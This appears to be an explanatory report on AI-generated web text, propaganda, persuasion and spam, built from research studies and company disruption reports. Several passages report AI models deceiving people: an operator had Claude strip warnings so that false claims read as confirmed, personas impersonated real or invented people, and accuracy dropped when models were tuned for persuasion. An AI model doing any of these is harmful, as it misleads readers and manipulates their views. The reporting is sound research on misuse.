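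The researchers studied search results because a personal feed depends heavily on what its owner has watched before. The sample covers a few days and a few popular hashtags, where people trying to attract views are likely to post. AI-generated content made up a quarter of the results for #health, but its share of everything on TikTok could therefore be much smaller.

More than 80% of the AI content in the TikTok results came from specialised accounts that use AI tools to produce and post material in bulk. Stanusch and colleagues compare their strategy to trying every combination on a lock. If a video costs almost nothing to make, an account can post hundreds and earn its money from the two or three that spread. An individual video can be inaccurate, dull or absurd (one popular genre showed Jesus made of shrimp) without doing the account much harm.

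### How to measure machine-written text

NewsGuard's analysts can examine a few thousand sites, but estimating the machine-written share of the whole web requires using software to judge hundreds of thousands of pages. An AI-text detector gives each page a score, and the researcher sets a cut-off above which a page counts as machine-written. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but misses more machine-written text. In one test that He and Govindan cite, reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% raised the share of machine-written texts missed from 20% to 27%.

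These errors make a detector risky evidence against any one writer. They matter less in a large sample, because anyone who knows how often each error occurs can correct the total. Let t be the true share of machine-written pages, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. The flagged share, f, consists of the machine-written pages that the detector catches and the human pages that it flags by mistake:

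f = t × d + (1 − t) × a

Solving for t gives:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 35% of all pages, and it catches 90% of machine-written pages but also wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The true machine-written share is then (0.35 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 38%. Out of 1,000 pages, about 382 would be machine-written. The detector would catch 344 of those and wrongly flag 6 of the other 618, for a total of 350 flags.

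| Flagged share | False alarm rate | Detection rate | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1% | 90% | 38% |
| 35% | 5% | 90% | 35% |
| 35% | 1% | 50% | 69% |
| 2% | 1% | 90% | 1.1% |

When machine text is rare, false alarms distort the estimate most. In the last row, humans wrote about half of the flagged pages. Once machine text is common, the detection rate matters more, and a detector that misses half of the machine text will badly undercount it.

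The detectors' false alarm rate is fairly easy to measure, because people wrote nearly everything that appeared before ChatGPT. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the search marketing agency Graphite, tested three commercial detectors on 15,700 articles published between January 2020 and November 2022. The detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of them. To measure the detection rate, Graphite generated 6,000 articles with three recent models, of which the detectors missed an average of 2% or less. Correcting for such small errors hardly changes the result.

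The detection rate can fall without warning when a new model comes out. In 2025 He and Govindan tested Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, and it worked well on sites they had made with the website builder Wix. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, they made 67 more sites, and their system identified none of them as machine-written. Using Pangram, a commercial detector, gave the right answer for all 67, but checking 100,000 sites with it would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. They kept Binoculars and presented their results as a lower limit.

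### How much of the web is machine-written

Several teams have run AI-text detectors on large samples of the web, and their main estimates of the machine-written share range from 10% to 50%. Much of the difference comes from what they counted. Graphite looked only at articles, which it sorted by publication date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive, sampled newly published websites.

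Two other teams measured old and new pages together, using Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) wrote *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* for Pew Research Center, and Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) wrote *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

| Source | What the sample covers | Share machine-written |
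|---|---|---|
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English text on websites published by mid-2025 | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English-language sites first archived in early 2026 | 20.9% of sites |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages online in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
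| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages online in August 2026 | 24% |

Most of these figures include text that a person wrote and a model then edited substantially. He and Govindan were stricter, counting a site only if nearly all of its prose appeared to come from a model.

The two figures of 35% don't independently confirm each other, because both teams used detectors from Pangram and could share the same errors. Their samples were also more than a year apart. The Pew figure covers an unusual part of the web, pages with a publication date that software can read. Pew Research Center reports in its notes on method that only 10 to 15% of pages have one. News articles and blog posts usually do, while restaurant menus usually don't.

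Pew's 10% is harder to reconcile with the 24% that Visokay and colleagues found a month later in the same archive, partly with the same free version of Pangram's detector. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's errors, while Pew reported the uncorrected share of flagged pages. If that were the only difference, the formula would imply that the detector caught just 38% of machine-written pages.

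Differences between the samples probably account for some of the gap. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and removed menus and other standard wording before running the detectors. Bestvater and colleagues used the archive's plain-text version of each page, in which menus can dilute the signs of AI. But Visokay and colleagues also included every language, which should have lowered their figure, since they found that machine text was most common in English. A range of a tenth to a quarter of all pages seems safer than either figure alone.

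All these figures are well below some forecasts. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

Graphite found that the machine-written share of new articles rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, then stayed near 50% from early 2025. In *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the share had levelled off. Yet Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of all pages was growing faster, by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, compared with 4.6 a year between early 2023 and early 2025.

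Both can be right, because if half of all new pages are machine-written, they keep raising the machine share of an archive that still consists mostly of older human pages. An archive of 1,000 human pages that gains 200 pages a year, half of them machine-written, would be 8% machine-written after one year, 14% after two and 19% after three.

In that example, however, growth slows each year, so a steady half of new articles can't by itself explain an acceleration. Site owners may be publishing more pages, or using models for pages that aren't articles. There is some evidence for the first explanation. Among established sites in Bing's search results, He and Govindan found that those that had switched to machine text typically had 2.3 times as many newly archived pages after ChatGPT's release as before. For sites that hadn't switched, the number fell by about 30%.

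Machine text is also unevenly spread across types of site. In early 2026 Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged 9.4% of pages on .com addresses and 4.6% on .org, but only 1.0% on .edu (mostly American universities) and 0.8% on .gov (American government). The .gov figure represents about five pages out of 669. The same detector had flagged about 1% of all pages before ChatGPT existed, so government sites may contain almost no machine text, or at least very little that it could recognise.

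Visokay and colleagues also sorted sites into six groups by how many other well-connected sites link to them. Machine text appeared on 11.6% of pages at the best-connected sites, such as the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% at the least connected. The two least-connected groups accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021. They include many content farms, but also the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant.

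### Search results and Google's rule

A content farm earns nothing from a page that nobody visits, so search engines have a great deal of power over it. In March 2024 Google added "scaled content abuse" to the list of practices for which it can demote or remove a site. The rule forbids publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, whether people or software write them. Accuracy doesn't affect whether a site breaks the rule, so twenty thousand correct but pointless posts could still violate it.

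Google expected the rule, together with changes to its ranking system, to reduce low-quality, unoriginal material in its results by 40%. In April 2024 it reported a 45% reduction. Google produced that figure itself, and it depends on how the company defines low quality.

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* provides a weak outside check. Graphite collected Google's first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and found that 14% of the articles were AI-generated. Its previous study, in May 2024, found 12%, but Graphite warned that the figures aren't directly comparable because it had changed detectors. The figures are evidence that machine-written articles had not taken over Google's results, but they can't show whether the rule was responsible, because both dates come after it.

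The detector Graphite used in 2025 had a false alarm rate of 4.2% and missed only 0.6% of machine text. With the correction, 14% becomes about 10%:

(0.14 − 0.042) / (0.994 − 0.042) ≈ 0.10

Machine-written articles made up about half of new articles but only a tenth of those in Google's results. They also tended to rank lower. Even before the correction, just 7% of top-ranked articles were AI-generated. Graphite suspects that publishers noticed this poor performance, which would help explain why the share of new articles stopped growing.

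The comparison exaggerates how well Google filters out machine-written text, because search results include many articles from before 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a model. A low rank may also have little to do with who wrote the text. Machine text is most common on sites that few others link to, and Google uses links to judge a site's importance, so a human-written article on the same site might rank just as low.

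Machine-written sites get into Bing's results much more easily. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and 44% of them returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top ten results. These sites ranked only slightly lower than others, with a median position of 12, compared with 11. All the searches were for how-to guides, a common subject for content farms, so other kinds of search might give a different result.

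Some of the sites had taken over old addresses. HackySackGame.com was an empty placeholder page in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries. CGS.org belonged to the Center for Governmental Studies, a non-profit organisation, in 1997 and later hosted articles on topics from the weather to tattoos. Whoever buys an abandoned address can also inherit its links from other sites, though He and Govindan didn't test whether such links improved these sites' rankings.

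Machine-written articles can be profitable even if they attract far fewer readers, because they cost so little to produce. At $5 in revenue per thousand visits, an article that costs $200 and gets 45,000 visits makes a profit of $25. One that costs ten cents makes almost the same profit from 5,000 visits.

Competition limits content farms' total gain, as it does with fake reviews, because new farms mostly take visits from each other and from human publishers. None of these studies measured the farms' income, and the number of pages is a poor measure of it.

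### More uniform and more cheerful, but not clearly less accurate

If models write plausible text without checking it, the web should contain more false statements as the machine-written share rises. Most Americans believe this is happening. Dolezal and colleagues surveyed 853 US adults about six supposed effects of AI text, then tested each on web pages published between August 2022 and May 2025. For every month, they measured a property of the pages, such as how many of the checked statements were false, and tested whether it changed with the share of AI text. A correlation of 1 would mean the two moved in perfect step, and 0 that they were unrelated.

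| Supposed effect | Respondents who agreed | Correlation with AI share | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | 61% | 0.47 (similarity of meaning) | Yes |
| More false statements | 75% | −0.19 (share of claims refuted) | No |
| More cheerful writing | 72% | 0.56 (share of positive pages) | Yes |
| Fewer links to sources | 70% | −0.12 (number of links) | No |
| Longer text that says less | 61% | −0.02 (how far text can be compressed) | No |
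| One generic style | 83% | 0.24 (overlap of three-letter sequences) | No |

(The 75% may be a misprint, since the published shares for agreement, disagreement and neutral answers to that question add up to 110%.)

Only the loss of variety and the more cheerful tone had clear support. Pages that the detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than human-written pages, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. Part of this difference may reflect who uses AI. Companies already described their products cheerfully before AI, and if they adopted it sooner than personal bloggers did, their pages would look cheerful and alike whether a person or AI wrote them.

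The finding on accuracy is the surprising one, but it came from a small test. A model picked out up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people checked them against reliable sources. Each person checked claims from five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages over nearly three years, or about seven or eight pages and fewer than 40 claims a month.

A test of that size would probably not detect a difference even if claims on machine-written pages were twice as likely to be false as those on human-written pages. Suppose, hypothetically, that the error rates are 10% and 5%. As the machine-written share rises from zero to 35%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. In a month with 35 claims, checkers would find an average of 2.4 false ones instead of 1.8, and random monthly variation would easily hide that increase.

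It also compared months with each other, when a direct comparison between machine-written and human pages would have been more informative. It counted a claim as false only if the checkers found evidence against it, so an invented detail about an obscure company would probably have been placed in the separate category for claims with too little evidence.

Dolezal and colleagues reported only that they found no significant evidence of a decline in accuracy. Their result is still evidence against the idea that the web is overrun with obvious falsehoods. If half the claims on machine-written pages had been false, the overall error rate would have risen from 5% to about 21%, an increase that even this test should have detected.

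The increase might be small for several reasons. Many machine-written pages rephrase something a person had already published, as the early AI news sites did with CNN's articles. A page about dog-walking may contain hardly any claims that a model could get badly wrong. Human writers also make mistakes, and the freelancers who wrote how-to articles for small flat fees had little time to check anything.

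Much of this text also comes from publishers whom a serious error would hurt. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive behind 80% of mostly machine-written sites, compared with 60% of other sites. But many of the mostly machine-written sites belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers, heating engineers and behavioural health clinics, and others were unpaid hobby projects about gemstones or the rules of board games. A plumber whose website gives the wrong phone number loses customers, and a clinic that misdescribes a treatment could face a complaint or a lawsuit. These businesses may use the same model as a content farm, but they have much more reason to check a page before publishing it.

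## Covert influence operations and whether false text persuades, 2023 to 2026

Operators of covert propaganda have little reason to check their facts, because readers don't know whom to complain to. But operators do need to avoid errors that reveal who wrote the text or that AI wrote it. In 2023, researchers found two AI-assisted networks on Twitter (now X) because the operators had made such errors.

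### Two networks that posted their refusals

For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. Most of the accounts they checked seemed to belong to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output, but some looked automated and kept linking to the same three websites. By following those links, the researchers found 1,140 accounts, which they named the "fox8" botnet after one of the sites.

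The network mainly promoted cryptocurrency. Its three websites took all their articles from established publications such as Vox and Forbes and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The articles could therefore be accurate even though the accounts recommending them were fake. These accounts had an average of 74 followers, about 14 of which were also part of the botnet.

Without the slips, the network would have been hard to find. Botometer, a tool for spotting automated accounts, classed almost all of the bots as human. OpenAI's AI-text detector did better in a test on equal numbers of known bots and known humans. But when Yang and Menczer applied the same cut-off to 1,986 random accounts, the detector flagged 815, mostly false alarms because real bots were rare. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Even "thank you" and "amen"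 scored above the cut-off.

The second network targeted Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, who was then in prison. One account replied to him that it could not fulfil a request because OpenAI's policy forbade targeted harassment. *Hey, fellow humans!* (Thomas, 2023), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, linked at least 64 accounts to the campaign. Posing as Americans who supported Ukraine, they suggested that Navalny was secretly working with the Russian government. Most of their posts appeared on weekdays during Moscow office hours, but Thomas could not establish who ran the accounts.

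Until September 2023 these accounts repeated identical or nearly identical messages. They then apparently switched to ChatGPT, and almost every post became different. Thomas found the new posts convincing one at a time, but strange together under the same tweet. Many used metaphors about food, including several kinds of gumbo, and supposed residents of different states kept mentioning the local weather. The operators were probably not fluent enough in English to notice the strangeness. Thomas warned that researchers who relied on repeated wording to connect accounts would lose that clue.

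### What the AI companies saw

OpenAI and Anthropic can sometimes observe an influence operation while the people running it are still writing. Both companies rate an operation's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, described five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, none rated above Category Two.

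Later reports covered more countries and more kinds of work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described comment spam apparently from the Philippines and influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) pointed out that operators can use different models for different steps, so one company's refusal may not stop a campaign.

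Two Chinese campaigns show that some operations depend little on false statements. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes fake Americans on X who blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, often alongside links to legitimate news stories. Many real Americans had the same complaint, so the deception was about who was posting it. The second campaign criticised US tariffs, and accounts connected to it falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI put the activity in Category One, with little or no visible engagement for most posts. The company had an interest in the matter because it needs data centres and was itself a target.

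A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 relied more on copying text than on generating it. The campaign centred on the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts that published an index of countries' "sovereignty" favourable to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site, but not to write the articles. Genuine scholarship was free to copy and probably looked more credible than anything they could have generated. Typical posts got few views, though the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

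The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers nine operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them used its model, Claude.

| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | What they used Claude for | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking operative in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts for a radio station | Category Four |
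| A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Category Two |
| A Turkish technology company | A platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, with about 1,000 fake accounts | Category Two |
| People working for Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | From about 2,000 views for one post to live television |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans and propaganda in several languages | Category Three |
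| One person in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Category Three |
| A network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation, videos and social media posts | Category Two |
| One person in Kenya | Political tweets in batches of 50 | Category One |
| A person working for officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, UN testimony and material for about 300 fake accounts | Category Three |

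Operators often intended the text to be inaccurate. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". When Claude marked some claims as unverified, one person working for Russian state media told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. The Kenyan operator used the same routine to advertise retail brands, and the French agency took opposite political sides for different audiences.

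Anthropic concluded that most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement. Seventy new websites had almost no readers. The widest reach came through state media, which already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, the operative worked through a station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded in 2017. With Claude, one person in an established newsroom could do the work of several, but the pattern supports the objection that distribution limits propaganda more than writing does.

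These reports can't show how common such operations are. A company sees only the operators it catches using its own models, and OpenAI had reported earlier in 2026 that China's strategy emphasised Chinese models that operators run themselves. Anthropic also picked its most notable cases and stopped some before they could build an audience, which makes the low reach less reassuring. The companies also seem to apply the scale differently. OpenAI describes Category Three as including some signs of a genuine audience, while Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation there without any evidence that its content had spread beyond the channels that posted it.

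An operation can also have an effect without fooling anyone. In August 2024, at least 37 accounts on X posted similar messages supporting Linda Reynolds, a former Australian defence minister who was involved in a defamation case. *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation* (Thomas, 2024) reports that only a handful of people saw the original posts. Hundreds of thousands then saw screenshots shared by users who suspected Reynolds of paying for the posts. News reports suggested a foreign state was responsible, her lawyer raised that possibility in court, and Reynolds had to deny any involvement.

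Thomas found no evidence for either theory. The accounts commented on varied news from three countries, took both sides, and followed many cryptocurrency promoters. She thought the accounts' owners probably meant to sell them as fake followers, and might barely have known who Reynolds was. She expects most deceptive AI content to come from people trying to make money, and state operations to make up a tiny share of activity on any platform.

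### A propaganda site before and after AI

Most reports on influence operations can't show what AI changed, because researchers first notice an operation after it has started using AI. DC Weekly is an exception. It posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation, which the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. Morgan Wack and three colleagues had a nearly complete record of its articles from before and after it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 on 20 September 2023. Their 2025 *PNAS Nexus* article, *Generative Propaganda*, shares its title with the study of influencers and consultants mentioned earlier.

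Before the switch, DC Weekly copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. Afterwards it used a model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers compared the two periods using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Daily output, compared with the busier part of the earlier period | 1 | 2.4 |
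| Variety of topics (higher means more varied) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Persuasiveness | Slightly higher | No significant difference |
| Credibility of the site | Equal | Equal |

The last two rows come from an experiment in which 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine. Reading an article from either period made people considerably more likely to agree with its main claim. AI therefore helped the site publish more articles, and more varied ones, without making them measurably more persuasive.

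Copying an article already took almost no effort, so generative AI probably increased output by making it easier to choose and adapt material. Mistakes in the published articles showed that a model had scored possible stories for importance and had been instructed to take a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government. The Gateway Pundit's articles already had a suitable slant, but a model could add one to articles from mainstream outlets and also translate Russian sources. Wack and his colleagues could not rule out that the operators had made other changes at the same time, such as adding staff.

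Nearly all of this material served only to make DC Weekly look like a newspaper, so errors in it would have mattered little even to the operators. The site's most successful lies were a few carefully invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, and so did members of the US Congress.

### Propaganda for chatbots to find

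The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that mostly republish and translate material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. Few people visit them. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The project suspected that the real target was AI, either through the text used to train models or through the pages that chatbots find when they search the web, and called this "LLM grooming".

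NewsGuard, the company that counts AI-run news sites, tested the idea in March 2025. In 450 prompts, it put 15 false claims from the network to ten leading chatbots, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about 33% of the time. Fifty-six of the answers linked to one of the network's pages. Some of the prompts assumed that a claim was true or asked for an article promoting it, so the 33% is not the rate that someone asking ordinary questions would encounter.

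Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and two colleagues disputed the alarm that August in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. In their own test of 416 answers from four chatbots, only 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of those references came in answers to narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little. The researchers blamed these "data voids" for the problem and found little evidence that the Pravda network had manipulated the models.

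The two explanations are partly compatible, because a propagandist who publishes millions of pages on every possible subject will fill some data voids, deliberately or not. But the critics' evidence counts against the stronger claim that the network had changed what chatbots say in general. It also suggests that the remedy is reliable reporting on the neglected subjects, since blocking 150 websites would leave the voids open for the next network.

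A page of this text is useful to the operators if it matches a question that few other pages answer, even if it is badly written and no person ever reads it.

### Agreement after reading an article

DC Weekly's readers were no less persuaded by machine-written propaganda than by the older kind, and an experiment in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, had found much the same. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists and researchers had traced to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on the subject of each. They asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the articles' main claims. Several of these claims were false or debatable, including one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico.

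| What people had read on the subject | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| The best of those on each subject | 52.7% |

Reading one article nearly doubled agreement with its claim, whether propagandists or GPT-3 had written it. GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the propagandists' when the researchers used all of its output, and about as persuasive after a little human editing.

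The 52.7% in the last row overstates how well GPT-3 would do in practice. Goldstein and colleagues used the survey answers to pick the best article on each subject, so the score is partly luck. A propagandist would have to guess in advance which of three articles would work best. The result is good evidence that GPT-3 can produce propaganda with little human effort, but weak evidence that it could write more persuasively than the people who already did this work.

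The survey has the same limits as CSET's earlier test of GPT-3's tweets, since its respondents probably knew little about the subjects and were certain to see the text. They also gave their opinions immediately, before they could read a correction. The survey does show that people can come to agree with a false claim when they have no particular reason to doubt it.

### The number of claims matters more than their accuracy

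Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) describes research in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The 76,977 British participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. A conversation moved opinions 41 to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

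The most persuasive strategy was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. A model told to do this shifted people's views by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which is surprising given how much of the public worry has been about personalised propaganda.

Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations, using a model to rate their accuracy and professional fact-checkers to test its ratings. About 81% were accurate, but changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o received the instruction to use facts, for example, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated what would happen if somebody combined the most persuasive model, instructions and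 training:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims (calculated from the two rows above) | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The extra falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. This is a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, the number of inaccurate claims made no clear difference to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

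A persuader therefore gains little from lying itself, but may save money by not checking claims. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. If that relationship were causal and applied equally to every claim, removing all 6.6 inaccurate claims would reduce the 15.9-point effect by about 2 points.

The same group then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, whom the researchers paid to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

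| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

GPT-3 had only matched human propagandists, but in this study the AI was clearly more persuasive than the human debaters, largely because it wrote more. It produced about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

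People were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. These results strongly support the view that inaccuracy does a persuader little harm, at least with an audience that has no time to look anything up.

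Most of the effect had faded when the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

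All of these people had also agreed to take part in a paid study, where political conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged that such attention would be hard to get outside a study, and that for mass persuasion, the number of people reached may matter more than how persuasive each message is. The operations that OpenAI and Anthropic caught mostly failed to get an audience.

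### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion outside surveys, on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without disclosing the experiment or the use of AI.

Some comments were written as if by invented people whose backgrounds suited the argument, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Personal experience counts as evidence on the forum, and readers had no way to check these false claims. For some comments, a second model had also predicted the reader's age, sex and politics from their old posts.

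According to the researchers' draft, between 9% and 18% of the AI's comments earned a delta, depending on the method, compared with about 3% for ordinary members. Comments that used the guesses about the reader did only slightly better than those that didn't, consistent with the small effect of personalisation in Hackenburg's 2025 survey. The draft was never peer reviewed, and ordinary members may have put little effort into many of their replies. A delta is a courtesy as well as a measure of persuasion, and nobody checked whether the changed opinions lasted.

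The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The moderators objected that people had not come to the forum to be experimented on, and that its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. They also complained that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the ethics committee again. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic, and that they had read each comment before posting it.

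The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said it would review such studies more strictly. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers decided not to publish, so one of the few attempts to measure AI persuasion on a real forum never received full scientific review.

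### The forecast of AI swarms

In January 2026 an international group of researchers warned in *Science* that the next stage could be "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. Unlike the older networks, which repeated a message, a swarm could join a community, learn its habits and discuss the message with its members, creating the impression that many independent people hold the same view.

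This was a forecast, and the article did not document a swarm that had changed an election or public opinion. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) makes a related argument, without new measurements, that invented people who talk to their targets are more dangerous than individual fake texts or pictures, because each makes the others more believable.

Some parts of the swarms described in the *Science* article already exist. The network that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group used a shared AI agent with long-term memory. It had the agent study about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. The Bangladeshi operator's software ran with very little supervision. Neither operation was a swarm of that kind, since people still ran both.

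Sceptics doubt that capability will turn into influence so easily. Inga Trauthig, an adviser to the International Panel on the Information Environment, told *The Guardian* that politicians may be reluctant to hand control of their campaigns to AI. Voters are also still more influenced by what they encounter offline, so an illicit campaign may not be worth the risk. Identity checks could keep many fake accounts off the platforms, and users might learn to ignore strangers who argue too fluently. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

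The fading of persuasion over time supports both sides. If one conversation leaves less than two points of change after several months, a campaign that reaches each person once will achieve little, but a swarm could contact the same people every week. No published experiment has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, or whether unpaid strangers would keep answering.

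## Spam and phishing email, measured in 2025 and 2026

Email is easier to study than propaganda because security companies keep archives of bad messages from before and after ChatGPT's release, and clicks are easier to count than changed opinions. Even so, most claims about AI-written spam rested on anecdotes until *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) measured it in hundreds of thousands of real messages. Barracuda Networks, an American email security company, had detected these emails between February 2022 and April 2025, and worked on the study with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago.

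The team ran three AI-text detectors on the emails. To calibrate them, it measured false alarms on emails from before ChatGPT and misses on a varied set of LLM-written malicious emails, much as Graphite did for web articles.

All three detectors showed a steady rise in LLM-written email after ChatGPT's release. Greenberg reports in *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* that the rise in spam was continual from November 2022 to early 2024. LLMs wrote at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise messages in April 2025, according to a cautious estimate from the team's most precise detector. Business email compromise is a targeted fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money or data. Typically, a company's finance chief gets an urgent transfer request that seems to come from the chief executive.

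### Better English and many versions

AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). They were no more urgent, though attackers often use urgency to rush people into mistakes. Wei Hao, the lead author, said in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) that attackers were mostly improving the quality of their emails rather than changing their strategies.

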